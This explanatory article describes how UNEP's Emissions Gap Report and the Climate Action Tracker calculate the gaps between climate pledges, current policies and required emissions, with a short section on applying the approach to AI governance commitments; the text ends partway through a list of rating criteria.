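# Gap reports: measuring the distance between pledges and needs, from greenhouse gas emissions to AI

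## What a gap report measures

A gap report is a regular, independent assessment that quantifies the difference between what governments have pledged to do about a shared problem and what assessors judge necessary. The best-known example is the Emissions Gap Report, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has published every year since 2010 and which covers global greenhouse gas emissions. Another is the Climate Action Tracker, produced by the research organisations Climate Analytics and the NewClimate Institute, which also rates individual countries. It covers 32 countries that account for around 80 per cent of global emissions, according to Climate Analytics.

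In October 2026 UNEP calculated that if every government kept its existing pledges, global emissions in 2035 would be 11–15 per cent below their 2025 level. The path UNEP used as its benchmark calls for a cut of 45 per cent, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reported. The purpose of a gap report is to produce these two numbers, and most of the work and argument is about how to calculate each one.

### Three levels and the distances between them

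Assessors begin by estimating three levels of emissions, all for the same future year:

- **Current policies:** the emissions to expect if governments carry on with the measures they have already adopted and do nothing more.
- **The pledged level:** the emissions to expect if every government keeps every promise.
- **The required level:** the emissions that assessors judge compatible, on stated assumptions, with the end goal, meaning the final outcome that the parties have agreed to reach. For climate the end goal is the temperature limit in the Paris Agreement of 2015: warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, with efforts to stop at 1.5°C.

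The IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on climate change, named all three in one heading of its latest synthesis report, "The Gap Between Mitigation Policies, Pledges and Pathways". Each gap is the difference between two of the three.

Ambition gap = pledged emissions − required emissions

Implementation gap = emissions under current policies − pledged emissions

Total gap = ambition gap + implementation gap

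The pledged level is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out of the sum. The total gap is emissions under current policies minus required emissions. Pledges determine how much of that gap comes from promises that are too weak and how much from promises that governments are not keeping, but they do not change the total until someone acts on them.

Suppose current policies lead to 60 units of emissions in some future year, pledges would bring this down to 50, and the goal requires 30. The implementation gap is 10, the ambition gap is 20 and the total gap is 30. The table shows what happens to these invented figures when governments change one thing at a time.

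| Case | Current policies | Pledged | Required | Implementation gap | Ambition gap | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Bolder pledges, same policies | 60 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Same pledges, stronger policies | 50 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Governments drop their pledges | 60 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In the table, bolder pledges halve the ambition gap and double the implementation gap without lowering emissions. The last two rows both show an implementation gap of zero, but in one case governments delivered what they pledged and in the other they stopped making pledges. Someone who looks only at the implementation gap can mistake the second case for success, so a careful assessor publishes both gaps.

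A country can also be on course to beat its own pledge. If it has promised to emit no more than 10 units but its current policies lead to 8, its implementation gap is minus 2. In a global sum, that surplus would hide another country's failure to deliver. Counting the pledged 10 units would also overstate the country's expected emissions. The Climate Action Tracker deals with such weak targets by using the current-policy estimate whenever it is lower, according to a footnote in its *Emissions Gaps* (2026).

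This arithmetic needs a common unit because countries emit different gases, and a tonne of methane and a tonne of carbon dioxide warm the planet by different amounts. Assessors convert each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same effect on a chosen measure of climate change over a chosen period. They then add up the results in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or GtCO2e. The unit is partly a convention. The IPCC notes in its glossary that the parties to the Paris Agreement had to settle on one set of conversion values, with a 100-year horizon, for their reporting. It also cautions that emissions that are equal on this scale are not necessarily equal in all their effects.

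The names of the gaps are less standardized than the unit. Ahead of the 2025 climate conference in Brazil, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a plan to close what Global Issues' *Deliver Emission Cuts, or Risk Locking the World Into 'Catastrophic Warming'* (2025) calls the "ambition and implementation gaps", which match the formulas above. The Climate Action Tracker's "target gap" is the ambition gap, but its "implementation gap" runs from current policies to the required level, which makes it the total gap. In November 2026 the Tracker put its target gap for 2035 at 17–24 GtCO2e and its implementation gap at 24–29 GtCO2e. Adding the two would count the ambition gap twice. Subtracting the target gap from the Tracker's implementation gap, low end from low end and high end from high end, leaves roughly 5–7 GtCO2e for the implementation gap as defined here, so on the Tracker's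 figures most of the shortfall comes from what governments have not promised.

The headline gap in UNEP's report compares two projections for a future year, so nobody can observe it directly, as they can last year's emissions. Summaries of these reports sometimes blur this point. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, describes UNEP's report as tracking the gap between actual emissions and where they ought to be, which is fair as shorthand.

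### Pledge and review

A gap report measures how far countries' combined pledges fall short of what is needed, which is an open question only when countries choose their own targets. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, developed countries took on binding targets that the parties had negotiated together, so the total was part of the agreement. Developing countries could take part by supplying offsets. Under pledge and review, each country sets its own target and others then examine it. This makes countries more willing to join. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* recounts that Kyoto's collectively negotiated targets probably kept some large polluters away, including the United States. But under pledge and review nobody guarantees that the targets add up to enough, so somebody has to add them up and check.

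Efforts to measure the climate gap began with the Copenhagen conference of December 2009. In the Copenhagen Accord, governments declared that deep emissions cuts were needed to hold warming below 2°C. Countries then submitted pledges for 2020, and within weeks UNEP made a first tally. According to EERE Network News' *Copenhagen Accord Pledges Fall Short of Climate Goals* (2010), the pledges of 60 countries pointed to global emissions of 48.8–51.2 GtCO2e in 2020, while a medium chance of staying below 2°C required 40–48.3 GtCO2e. The gap was therefore between 0.5 and 11.2 GtCO2e.

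A spread that wide was of little use to negotiators, and several research groups were publishing conflicting estimates of their own. UNEP, the European Climate Foundation and Mexico's National Institute of Ecology therefore convened individuals from 25 groups for a six-month assessment of the existing studies. UNEP published the resulting report, *The Emissions Gap Report*, in November 2010. By then 140 countries had associated themselves with the Accord and 85 of them had made pledges. The participants noted that countries had not negotiated how to divide the effort needed to meet the temperature limit, so there were only the countries' own offers to analyse.

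Their central estimates for 2020 were these. Business as usual, which here meant a world without the pledges, would lead to 56 GtCO2e. A "likely" chance of staying below 2°C, meaning better than 66 per cent, required about 44. The total gap was thus 12. For the pledges the assessment gave four figures, because two matters were still open:

- **Conditions.** Some countries had made a modest offer without conditions and a bolder one that depended on finance, or on ambitious action by others.
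- **Accounting rules.** Lenient rules would let industrialised countries count carbon that existing forests were going to absorb in any case, and carry over unused emission allowances from the Kyoto period.

With modest offers and lenient rules, emissions would reach 53 GtCO2e and the ambition gap would be 9. With bold offers and strict rules, emissions would reach 49 and the gap would be 5, about as much as all the world's cars, buses and trucks emitted in 2005. Modest offers with strict rules would lead to 52, and bold offers with lenient rules to 51. These comparisons were arguably more useful to negotiators than the headline gap, because they showed that tightening rules little known outside the talks would cut emissions by 1–2 billion tonnes a year, and that moving from the modest to the bold offers would cut them by another 2–3 billion.

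The UNEP assessment also reported the uncertainty in its estimate. There was no gap when the highest estimate of the required level was combined with the lowest estimate of expected emissions, but the opposite extremes gave a gap of more than 20 GtCO2e.

Even the 2°C goal was less firm than it looks in retrospect. The Copenhagen conference only "took note" of the Accord rather than adopting it. The text gave no baseline for the 2°C, so the assessors assumed that it meant 2°C above pre-industrial levels. Governments had not chosen the 66 per cent chance of meeting the goal either, and accepting a chance of 50–66 per cent would have made the gap about 1 GtCO2e smaller. The first gap report depended on having the 2°C goal, but its participants had to supply much of what was needed to turn it into a required emissions level for 2020. They also stated that they were not endorsing pledge and review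 over an approach based on negotiated targets.

The Climate Action Tracker started a year earlier, in 2009, with a narrower comparison. According to its *CAT rating methodology* (2021), it at first rated only a government's target, and only against the country's fair share, the part of the global effort it ought to bear under some principle of equity. Of the three levels, the rating compared the pledged with the required and left out current policies. The Tracker's analysts added policies later because emissions kept rising while governments set more targets.

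The Paris Agreement then made pledge and review permanent. Every party must submit a nationally determined contribution (NDC), its own climate pledge, renew it every five years, make it more ambitious over time and pursue domestic policies aimed at achieving it. The treaty does not prescribe how large the contribution must be. *Paris+10 diagnosis* (Torres Gunfaus, Deprez and Kauffmann, 2025) describes the result as an enhanced version of the older model, with shared metrics that let third parties judge whether the self-chosen pledges are adequate and so bring political pressure to bear at home. Under the treaty's official reviews, countries report on progress towards their own NDCs, and every five years a global stocktake examines how far all of them together have come. Neither procedure is designed to tell a particular government that its pledge is too small. Outsiders do that, and the five-year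 cycle gives them a new set of pledges to add up and a date by which people may want the results.

### The same question for AI

Companies and governments have made many promises about AI safety. Companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and sixteen developers signed a further set at the Seoul summit in May 2024. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) places that summit in a series of government summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. Governments have also endorsed principles of their own. The Next Web (2026) reported that a UN scientific panel on AI counted more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines worldwide and found that hardly anyone tests whether they work. Some of the company promises have already weakened, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). This resembles a pledge-and-review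 system with little review.

AI has no counterpart to the 2°C limit. All 193 UN member states met to discuss AI governance for the first time in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. They have not agreed on any outcome that an assessor could measure. The Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement, links AI governance to advancing all human rights, which are not measured on a single scale as temperature is. Of the three levels in the formulas, an assessor of AI can therefore find out something about current practice and pledges, but the required level is missing. That level is needed to calculate the ambition gap and the total gap, but not the implementation gap.

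Two gaps that might be measured recur in the debate. A safeguards gap is the difference between the protections in place for AI systems and those that a stated standard requires. If the standard is a company's own promise, the safeguards gap is a kind of implementation gap. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) took this approach, scoring 16 companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against the eight commitments of 2023. A capacity gap is the difference between the staff, money, institutions and technical means that a country has for governing AI and those that assessors judge it to need. The UN panel warned of something like this in the report that The Next Web covered, saying that poorer nations risk being unable to inspect or audit the systems they depend on. More is better for both safeguards and capacity, so these gaps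 are calculated by subtracting what exists from what is required, the reverse of the calculation for emissions.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal for an AI report modelled on UNEP's, with a pledged level, a required level and a stated distance between them. Proposals that draw on climate policy have mostly borrowed other parts of it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) concluded from climate policy that a shared, science-based picture of the problem is an important first step towards collective action. Providing that picture is more the IPCC's job than UNEP's. The Harvard International Review article draws on the Paris Agreement itself, under which countries set their own contributions.

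Other plans come closer in purpose. *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) proposed a standing international observatory as a step the world could agree on at once and a necessary condition for more serious regulation later. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) gathers evidence on how countries turn their commitments into practice. In July 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, announced an independent report titled "Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress". Progress is easier to measure than a gap because it takes only a starting point and a later observation, whereas to publish a gap the assessors would also have to say how much is enough.

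## How UNEP calculates the emissions gap

UNEP still follows the order that the first assessors used in 2010. It estimates current emissions, then the pledged level and the required level, and subtracts the required level from the pledged one. Analysts also use the pledges to estimate warming this century, and this is the number that tends to appear in headlines. The seventeenth report, *The point of return*, was published on 21 October 2026. It is a useful example because UNEP revised the required level in it while the treaty's goal stayed the same.

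### Current emissions

The world emitted 58.4 GtCO2e in 2025, plus or minus 5.5. Analysts estimate emissions of each gas separately and add them up. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels is the easiest to estimate, because energy statistics record how much coal, oil and gas people burned. Emissions from land use are much harder, because analysts have to estimate how much carbon forest fires and clearing released and how much regrowth absorbed.

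Estimated total emissions were 0.1 GtCO2e lower in 2025 than in 2024, but UNEP declined to say whether emissions had really fallen. The direction of the change depended on land-use emissions, the uncertain part of the total. Carbon Brief reported that these fell slightly more than fossil and other emissions rose, with fossil emissions up 0.4–1.1 per cent. UNEP's executive summary, which the website Desdemona Despair (2026) reprints, puts the land-use fall at about 0.5 GtCO2e and attributes it partly to a quieter year for wildfires.

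Revisions to UNEP's estimate for a past year can be larger than the annual change in emissions. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) put 2024 emissions at 57.7 GtCO2e, whereas the 2026 figures imply about 58.5. This revision of about 0.8 GtCO2e is eight times the change in emissions from 2024 to 2025.

### From pledges to tonnes

Governments write their NDCs in different forms. Some promise a percentage cut from a past year's emissions, which converts into tonnes fairly directly. Others promise to cut emissions per unit of economic output, or to keep emissions a certain amount below what they would otherwise have expected. Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year and promises to halve its emissions per unit of output by 2035. It can keep that promise while emitting 100 million tonnes if its economy doubles, or 150 million if its economy triples. Analysts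 therefore need a growth forecast to convert such a pledge into tonnes, and a new forecast changes the result even if the pledge stays the same.

As in 2010, some pledges depend on support from other countries, so UNEP calculates the pledged level twice, once with only the unconditional pledges and once with the conditional ones added. In the 2025 report, 2035 emissions would be about 12 per cent below 2019 levels with the unconditional pledges alone and about 15 per cent below with both. The 2026 range of 11–15 per cent, measured from 2025, also runs from unconditional pledges to all pledges. The difference of four percentage points, on 2025 emissions of 58.4 GtCO2e, is a little over 2 GtCO2e. Donor countries could achieve roughly that much extra reduction by paying for what poorer countries have already offered to do.

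Only 60 parties, accounting for 63 per cent of emissions, had submitted or announced targets for 2035 by 30 September, the cut-off date for the 2025 report. The 2026 report had new pledges from around two thirds of all countries. UNEP's analysts have to make assumptions about the rest, and these matter most for large countries. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. UNEP's 2025 figures still included its pledge, with a warning that they would change once it left. *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*, from the International Energy Agency, treats the American commitments as abandoned.

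A pledge can also be so weak that analysts learn little from it about future emissions. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who contributed to the report, observed that countries on track to meet their targets have typically set targets that allow much higher emissions than current trends would produce.

Several modelling groups do these conversions separately, each using its own growth forecasts and its own interpretation of vague pledges. UNEP takes the median, or middle value, of their results and publishes a range around it. A single outlying result has little effect on the median. If five groups estimated future emissions at 47, 49, 50, 52 and 62, the median would be 50, and it would still be 50 if the last estimate were 72.

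### The required level

To find out how low emissions would have to be, UNEP uses integrated assessment models, which are simplified simulations of the world's economy, energy systems and land use. A modeller sets a limit on warming or on total emissions, and the model searches for the cheapest combination of measures that stays within it, across all countries and the whole century. This is what "least-cost" means in the reports. Because the model minimises the world's total cost, it places cuts wherever they are cheapest and does not determine who should pay for them.

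Scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate responds to a given quantity of emissions, so no scenario guarantees a particular temperature. Analysts therefore run each scenario through a simple climate model many times, varying the strength of the response within the range that the evidence allows, and count how often warming stays below the limit. If it does so in two runs out of three, the scenario has a 66 per cent chance of meeting the limit. UNEP groups the scenarios by their chances and by how far temperatures rise along the way, and reports the median and spread of emissions in each group.

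In the group of scenarios used as the 2026 benchmark, the middle value is a 45 per cent cut in emissions from 2025 levels by 2035. The range is 30 to 60 per cent, according to the summary on Desdemona Despair.

### The subtraction

With these figures anyone can work out the gap. Taking the upper end of the pledged range, which counts the conditional pledges:

Pledged level in 2035 = 58.4 × (1 − 0.15) = 49.6 GtCO2e

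Required level in 2035 = 58.4 × (1 − 0.45) = 32.1 GtCO2e

Ambition gap = 49.6 − 32.1 = 17.5 GtCO2e

If only the unconditional pledges count, the pledged level is 52.0 GtCO2e and the gap is 19.9 GtCO2e. For 2030, the benchmark is an 18 per cent cut and the pledges amount to 5–8 per cent, so the same calculation gives a gap of only 6–8 GtCO2e. The gap more than doubles by 2035 because the benchmark falls steeply after 2030 while the pledged cuts barely speed up.

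UNEP's published gap for 2035, counting conditional pledges, is 16 GtCO2e, lower than the 17.5 calculated here. Rounding cannot account for all of the difference, because even a pledged cut of 15.4 per cent and a required cut of 44.6 per cent would leave a gap of 17. A lower starting level in the models does not explain the difference on its own either. Starting from about 53 instead of 58.4 would produce the published 16, but it would make the result for a second gap less accurate. UNEP publishes a gap of 6 to a scenario that keeps warming below 2°C and needs a 24 per cent cut, and the calculation gives 5.3 from 58.4 but only 4.8 from 53.

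The difference more likely arises because the percentages and the tonnes are separate medians. Each scenario starts from its own modelled level of 2025 emissions, so the scenario with the median percentage cut may not be the one with the median tonnage in 2035. For example, if emissions in three scenarios fall from 60 to 36, from 60 to 33 and from 70 to 35, the cuts are 40, 45 and 50 per cent. The median cut is 45 per cent and the median end point is 35. But a 45 per cent cut from a measured 58.4 gives 32, which makes the gap 3 units too large. Subtracting tonnes from tonnes avoids this error, so 16 is the better figure to quote, and 17.5 is a check that it is about the right size.

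A difference of 1.5 GtCO2e is small compared with the other uncertainties. Changing the estimate of current emissions by the full 5.5 GtCO2e moves the derived gap by less than 2 GtCO2e, because the pledged and required levels rise and fall with it. The choice of scenario has a far larger effect. A required cut of 30 per cent leaves a gap of about 9 GtCO2e, while a cut of 60 per cent leaves a gap of about 26 GtCO2e. For the below-2°C scenario, the required cuts range from 9 to 51 per cent. If the required cut is 9 per cent, the pledges would be more than enough if governments kept them all. If it is 51 per cent, the gap would be 21 GtCO2e. The first assessment, in 2010, found a similar overlap between pledged and required emissions levels.

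### From pledges to degrees

UNEP also calculates how much warming the pledges would lead to, because most people find a temperature easier to grasp than a number of gigatonnes. This calculation doesn't use the required level. Analysts take the pledged emissions up to 2035, extend them to the end of the century and run the result through the climate model. The extension requires considerable judgement, since few governments have said in detail what they will do after 2035. UNEP generally assumes that they keep up a similar level of effort.

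UNEP publishes the temperature that warming has a 66 per cent chance of staying below, which is a cautious estimate rather than a central one. Jendrischik (2026) explains in *Emissions Gap Report 2026* that UNEP's 2.8°C estimate for current policies leaves about a one in three chance of more warming than that by 2100, and a one in ten chance of more than 3.4°C. Temperatures would also keep rising after 2100.

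| Warming this century (°C) | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| NDCs | 2.6–2.8 | 2.3–2.5 | 2.6 |
| NDCs and all net-zero pledges | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Progress in climate diplomacy explains less than half of the 0.3°C drop in the middle row between 2024 and 2025. UNEP attributed 0.1°C to changes in its own methods. Another 0.1°C depended on the American pledge, which was about to lapse. That left about 0.1°C for everything else, and UNEP concluded that the new NDCs had "barely moved the needle".

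The Jamaica Gleaner (2025) attributed the lost tenth of a degree to the Trump administration's policies, whereas UNEP's key messages tie it to the withdrawal of the American pledge. Weaker policies raise the first row of the table, while a withdrawn pledge raises the second and third. But once a country has no pledge, analysts have little to go on except its policies, so weakening those policies affects all three rows.

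The American withdrawal explains most of the 2026 figure. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reported that governments' commitments now pointed to 2.6°C. The 2025 range becomes 2.4–2.6°C once the 0.1°C that UNEP had attributed to the withdrawal is added. The withdrawal alone therefore accounts for the increase from the upper end of the 2025 range, which counts only unconditional pledges, but leaves 0.2°C to explain from the lower end. Rogelj attributes the worsening since the previous report mainly to US policy rollbacks. According to the Mail & Guardian, the 2025 report had already projected that policy reversals would add a gigatonne to American emissions by 2030. The NewClimate Institute reported that the Climate Action Tracker's projection for pledges and targets had also risen by 0.1°C in late 2025, largely because of the withdrawal.

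The same pledges that looked worse in degrees looked better in tonnes, because UNEP had changed the level it compared them with.

### How the 2026 report redrew the required level

Until 2025 UNEP's benchmark for 1.5°C was a group of scenarios with "no or limited overshoot". Overshoot is a period in which warming exceeds a limit before it comes back down, and "limited" meant that it exceeded the limit by less than 0.1°C. According to Jendrischik, modellers built these scenarios between 2015 and 2020 for the IPCC's sixth assessment and assumed that emissions would start to fall in about 2020. The well-known target of cutting emissions by 43 per cent between 2019 and 2030 also comes from these scenarios.

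Emissions kept rising, and by 2025 they were almost 80 per cent above the level that this target sets for 2030. The world would have to cut emissions by about 11 per cent a year for five years to reach that level. The 2026 report states that the opportunity to do so has gone. Its new benchmark, the "lowest 1.5°C overshoot scenario", assumes stringent action from 2025. This scenario has a 66 per cent chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50 per cent chance of bringing warming back to 1.5°C or lower by 2100.

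The table compares the same pledges, conditional ones included, with the old benchmark, the new one and the updated scenario for 2°C.

| Scenario | Cuts begin | Peak warming | Cut needed by 2035 | Gap in 2035 (GtCO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C with no or limited overshoot (old benchmark) | about 2020 | about 1.6°C | 55% below 2019 | 25 |
| Lowest 1.5°C overshoot (new benchmark) | 2025 | 1.7–1.8°C | 45% below 2025 | 16 |
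| Below 2°C | 2025 | 1.9°C | 24% below 2025 | 6 |

Changing the benchmark reduced the gap by 9 GtCO2e without any government action, about four times as much as all the conditional pledges would. Rogelj warned readers not to mistake the smaller gap for progress, since it resulted from a worse benchmark. Although the new benchmark leads to a worse outcome, it requires faster cuts. Emissions must fall by 5.7 per cent a year between 2025 and 2035, compared with 5.0 per cent a year from 2019 under the old benchmark.

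UNEP's 2025 report kept the old benchmark but included a trial scenario called "rapid mitigation action from 2025", in which warming exceeds 1.5°C by no more than about 0.3°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. In September 2026 UNEP published a separate report on overshoot. According to Eos, that report calls such a path "by no means an acceptable or preferred pathway" but the best option left. Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, told journalists that 1.5°C was still the goal and that the world would now have to approach it from above, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

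The scientific case for dropping the old scenarios is strong. A review led by Reisinger (2025) calculated that, from the start of 2025, the world could emit carbon dioxide at current rates for less than four years and still have an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. The reviewers knew of no historical precedent, and no scenario from the global models, in which emissions fell fast enough to stay within that budget. JPI Climate (2026), a European research network, reports that none of the pathways assessed so far stabilises warming at 1.5°C without temporarily exceeding it. An emissions level that can no longer be reached is of little use for judging a pledge for 2035, because every possible pledge would fall short of it.

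Climate Analytics, the Tracker's co-producer, agrees with that much, and its own study called the older pathways "increasingly outdated" (Climate Analytics, 2025). But in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), it sharply criticised the September report, saying that UNEP had analysed the problem at length and the solutions poorly, with little mention of phasing out fossil fuels. The complaint is about that report, but the gap calculation raises the same worry. If an official body announces that 1.5°C will be exceeded whatever happens, some governments may conclude that the limit no longer binds them.

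### What the treaty fixes and what analysts choose

The Paris Agreement specifies very little of this calculation. It gives the two temperatures and calls for a balance between human emissions and removals of greenhouse gases in the second half of the century. The lower temperature has since become more prominent. In a submission to the UN climate talks, the COP Universities Alliance notes that the International Court of Justice has called 1.5°C the "agreed primary temperature goal". At the 2025 conference in Brazil, governments resolved to limit the size and duration of any overshoot. They did not say how large an overshoot would be acceptable or how long it could last, so analysts have to choose those numbers, along with several others.

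UNEP chose a probability of 66 per cent for the peak temperature in its benchmark and about 50 per cent for the return to 1.5°C. If both used the same probability, either the peak would be lower or the temperature in 2100 would be higher. JPI Climate, which uses 50 per cent throughout, puts the lowest achievable peak at around 1.7°C. A very risk-averse government could reasonably want a 90 per cent chance of staying below 1.8°C, and nothing in the treaty rules that out. That choice would require deeper cuts and produce a larger gap.

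The start year is the choice most open to criticism, because an assessor who moves it later whenever governments miss a benchmark will keep producing gaps that look closable and leave out the years of delay. UNEP has partly guarded against this by plotting the old benchmark beside the new one and printing the gap of 25 that the old one would have left. It also cannot move the start year many times, because every five years of emissions at the current rate adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. A start in 2030 would raise the peak to 1.8–1.9°C, which is practically the below-2°C scenario. Even the present start year, 2025, is somewhat fictional, since emissions did not fall noticeably that year and the report that assumed stringent action from then came out in October 2026.

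Analysts differ on how far and for how long warming should be allowed to overshoot 1.5°C. Climate Analytics built its own scenario for "highest possible ambition", also starting in 2025. It projects that warming would peak at about 1.7°C, much as in UNEP's benchmark, but then fall to about 1.2°C by 2100, after some 40 years above the limit. Both scenarios are meant to be consistent with the same treaty. The difference matters because ice sheets and coral reefs respond to the time spent above 1.5°C as well as to the peak, but an emissions gap calculated only for 2035 doesn't reflect it.

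UNEP's benchmark also assumes that the world will remove roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air over the century and store it permanently. That is about eight years of current carbon dioxide emissions. This assumption affects the gap in 2035 because models that include cheap removal in the 2070s allow more emissions in the 2030s. The required level then rises and the gap shrinks, although the machines and forests needed for that removal do not yet exist. UNEP acknowledges that the world's ability to remove so much is uncertain. If it proves impossible, today's estimate of the gap is too low.

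The last group of choices concerns cost and feasibility. A model that only minimizes cost may produce a scenario in which nuclear plants are built faster than ever before or energy crops cover farmland. The designers of the 2026 benchmark therefore set limits they call guardrails, which Rogelj lists. Near-term growth in hydropower, nuclear, wind and solar power and in underground carbon storage has to reflect current trends and projects already planned or under construction. Other limits protect biodiversity and food supplies and restrict bioenergy and carbon storage.

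These restrictions are sensible, because the benchmark would be unrealistic without them. But the first kind makes the benchmark somewhat circular, because the required level then depends in part on what governments and companies have been doing. If they plan too few power plants, fewer can be built in the model over the next decade, and the benchmark becomes more lenient. UNEP reduces this problem by applying these restrictions only to the near term, but doesn't eliminate it. Any required level based on what is still feasible will have the same problem.

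### Who writes and controls the report

UNEP publishes the report, but outside researchers do much of the work. The 2025 edition lists nine authors and editors (Olhoff, Lamb and colleagues, 2025). Anne Olhoff, the chief editor, directs the UNEP-Copenhagen Climate Centre (Shah, *Five Facts You Need To Know*, 2026). The executive summary of the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (UNEP, 2025) carries the usual disclaimer that the views are the authors' and not necessarily UNEP's.

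A steering committee oversees the work. Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes it as independent, but "independent of governments" would be more exact, because its members have ties to the authors or the data. In 2025 the committee included Niklas Höhne of the NewClimate Institute, whose colleague Takeshi Kuramochi co-led the chapter on pledges, according to NewClimate Institute (2025). The same institute co-produces the Climate Action Tracker. IIASA, a research institute in Austria, also had one researcher on the committee and another, Rogelj, among the authors. The field is small, so it would be hard to staff such a report with experts who had no connection to one another. But because of this overlap, when UNEP and the Tracker arrive at similar numbers, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate teams.

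Governments can comment on the report before publication, but unlike the summaries of IPCC reports, it does not need their line-by-line approval. They do have some financial leverage, because UNEP gets most of its income from voluntary contributions, chiefly from member states, including many whose pledges it judges.

In 2025, after the formal comment period had closed, the United States government asked UNEP to remove U.S. data from the report. Andersen disclosed the request and called it "obviously impossible", since all countries share one atmosphere, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. UNEP published the report with the U.S. data, including its estimate that the country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would add a tenth of a degree to projected warming.

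Andersen's reason was as much practical as principled. Without one of the largest emitters, the total would not be global, and subtracting the required level from it would produce a meaningless number. UNEP could also refuse because it did not need the US government's cooperation to get the figures. Researchers can estimate a country's emissions from energy statistics and other public data whether or not its government wants them to.

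## How the Climate Action Tracker rates countries

The size of the global gap does not determine how much of it each government should close. If the world has to cut another 16 GtCO2e by 2035, Germany's share could depend on its population, wealth, past emissions or how cheaply it can cut. The Paris Agreement calls for efforts that reflect countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", but governments have never agreed on how to use that principle to calculate each country's cuts.

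The Climate Action Tracker rates each government against two benchmarks. The first, a modelled domestic pathway, is the path a country's emissions would take if the world met the temperature limit at the lowest total cost. The second, a fair share, is the amount the country could emit under principles of equity. Because a country can meet its fair share partly by paying for cuts elsewhere, that share can be far below the lowest emissions the country could reach at home.

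### What is feasible at least cost

Modelled domestic pathways come from the same kind of scenarios that UNEP uses. The models give results for large regions, so the analysts break the results down by country, using steps described in the Climate Action Tracker's *Modelled domestic pathways*. They first discard scenarios that depend on implausible amounts of carbon removal, such as more than 3.6 billion tonnes a year from new forests in the second half of the century. For energy, industry and waste, they assume that each country's emissions per unit of economic output move gradually towards the figure for its region and reach it in 2100. For agriculture, they assume that each country keeps the share of regional emissions it had in 2015.

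This gives a national path for every scenario. The analysts group the paths by the warming each scenario leads to and use the median path in each group as the country's threshold for that level of warming. Since September 2023 they have used newer scenarios from the IPCC's sixth assessment.

Under this method, a country with a carbon-intensive economy can emit more at first, because its path starts from its actual emissions per unit of output. The Climate Action Tracker acknowledges another weakness. The models rely heavily on land outside the rich countries to absorb carbon, and they keep fossil fuels in use longer than more detailed studies find necessary. As a result, they show rich countries reaching net zero later than those countries could. The Tracker uses least-cost pathways "in absence of a better method", according to its *Germany* page.

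### What is fair

To estimate fair shares, the analysts collect studies that divide a global emissions total among countries according to some idea of fairness. The collection includes more than 40 studies that the IPCC used in its fifth assessment, newer work and the Tracker's own calculations. The Climate Action Tracker sorts them into seven categories:

- **Responsibility:** countries that emitted more in the past make larger cuts.
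- **Capability or need:** richer or more developed countries make larger cuts.
- **Equality:** emissions per person become the same everywhere.
- **Equal cumulative emissions:** total emissions per person, added up over many years, become the same everywhere.
- **Responsibility, capability and need:** a combination that also protects poor countries' right to develop.
- **Capability and cost:** every country bears a similar cost relative to the size of its economy.
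- **Staged approaches:** countries take on different commitments in stages, depending on several indicators.

Each category has equal weight, however many studies it contains. The analysts drop the top and bottom 5 per cent of the weighted results, and the rest form the country's fair share range. They then look for the relative position, the same in every country's range, at which the countries' emissions add up to the global total for a given level of warming.

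Suppose there are only two countries. Studies put the rich country's fair emissions at 20–60 units and the poor country's at 40–160, and a 1.5°C path allows 80 units in total. One eighth of the way up each range is 25 units for the rich country and 55 for the poor one, which add up to 80. If a 2°C path allows 100 units, the matching point is a quarter of the way up each range, at 30 and 70. A pledge of 28 units by the rich country would fall between its two thresholds and earn the second-best rating.

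The 1.5°C threshold is near the strict end of both ranges in the example, as it is in the Tracker's real ranges. If each of the two countries used the formula that suited it best, together they would emit 220 units. A target can therefore be fair according to some published studies and still get a poor rating, because warming would stay below 2°C only if other countries did much more than their share.

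The fair share is stricter than the domestic pathway for most developed countries and more generous for most developing countries. Some developed countries would have to reach roughly zero emissions within a decade to meet their fair share at home. The Tracker uses the difference between the fair share and the domestic pathway as a guide to who should provide climate finance and who should receive it.

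### From separate ratings to one verdict

The Climate Action Tracker sorts countries into five categories. Each category corresponds to the warming expected if every country made a comparable effort.

| Category | Warming equivalent |
|---|---|
| 1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible | 1.5°C |
| Almost sufficient | Below 2°C, but not well below |
| Insufficient | 2–3°C |
| Highly insufficient | 3–4°C |
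| Critically insufficient | Above 4°C |

The analysts rate up to four things:

- **Policies and action.** They estimate the country's emissions in 2030 under current policies and apply whichever yardstick is kinder. This is the domestic pathway for most developed countries and the fair share for most developing ones.
- **Domestic or internationally supported target.** They compare a country's pledge with its domestic pathway. If the country needs outside help, they use its conditional pledge.
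- **Fair share target.** They compare what the country has promised to do with its own resources, at home or abroad, with its fair share.
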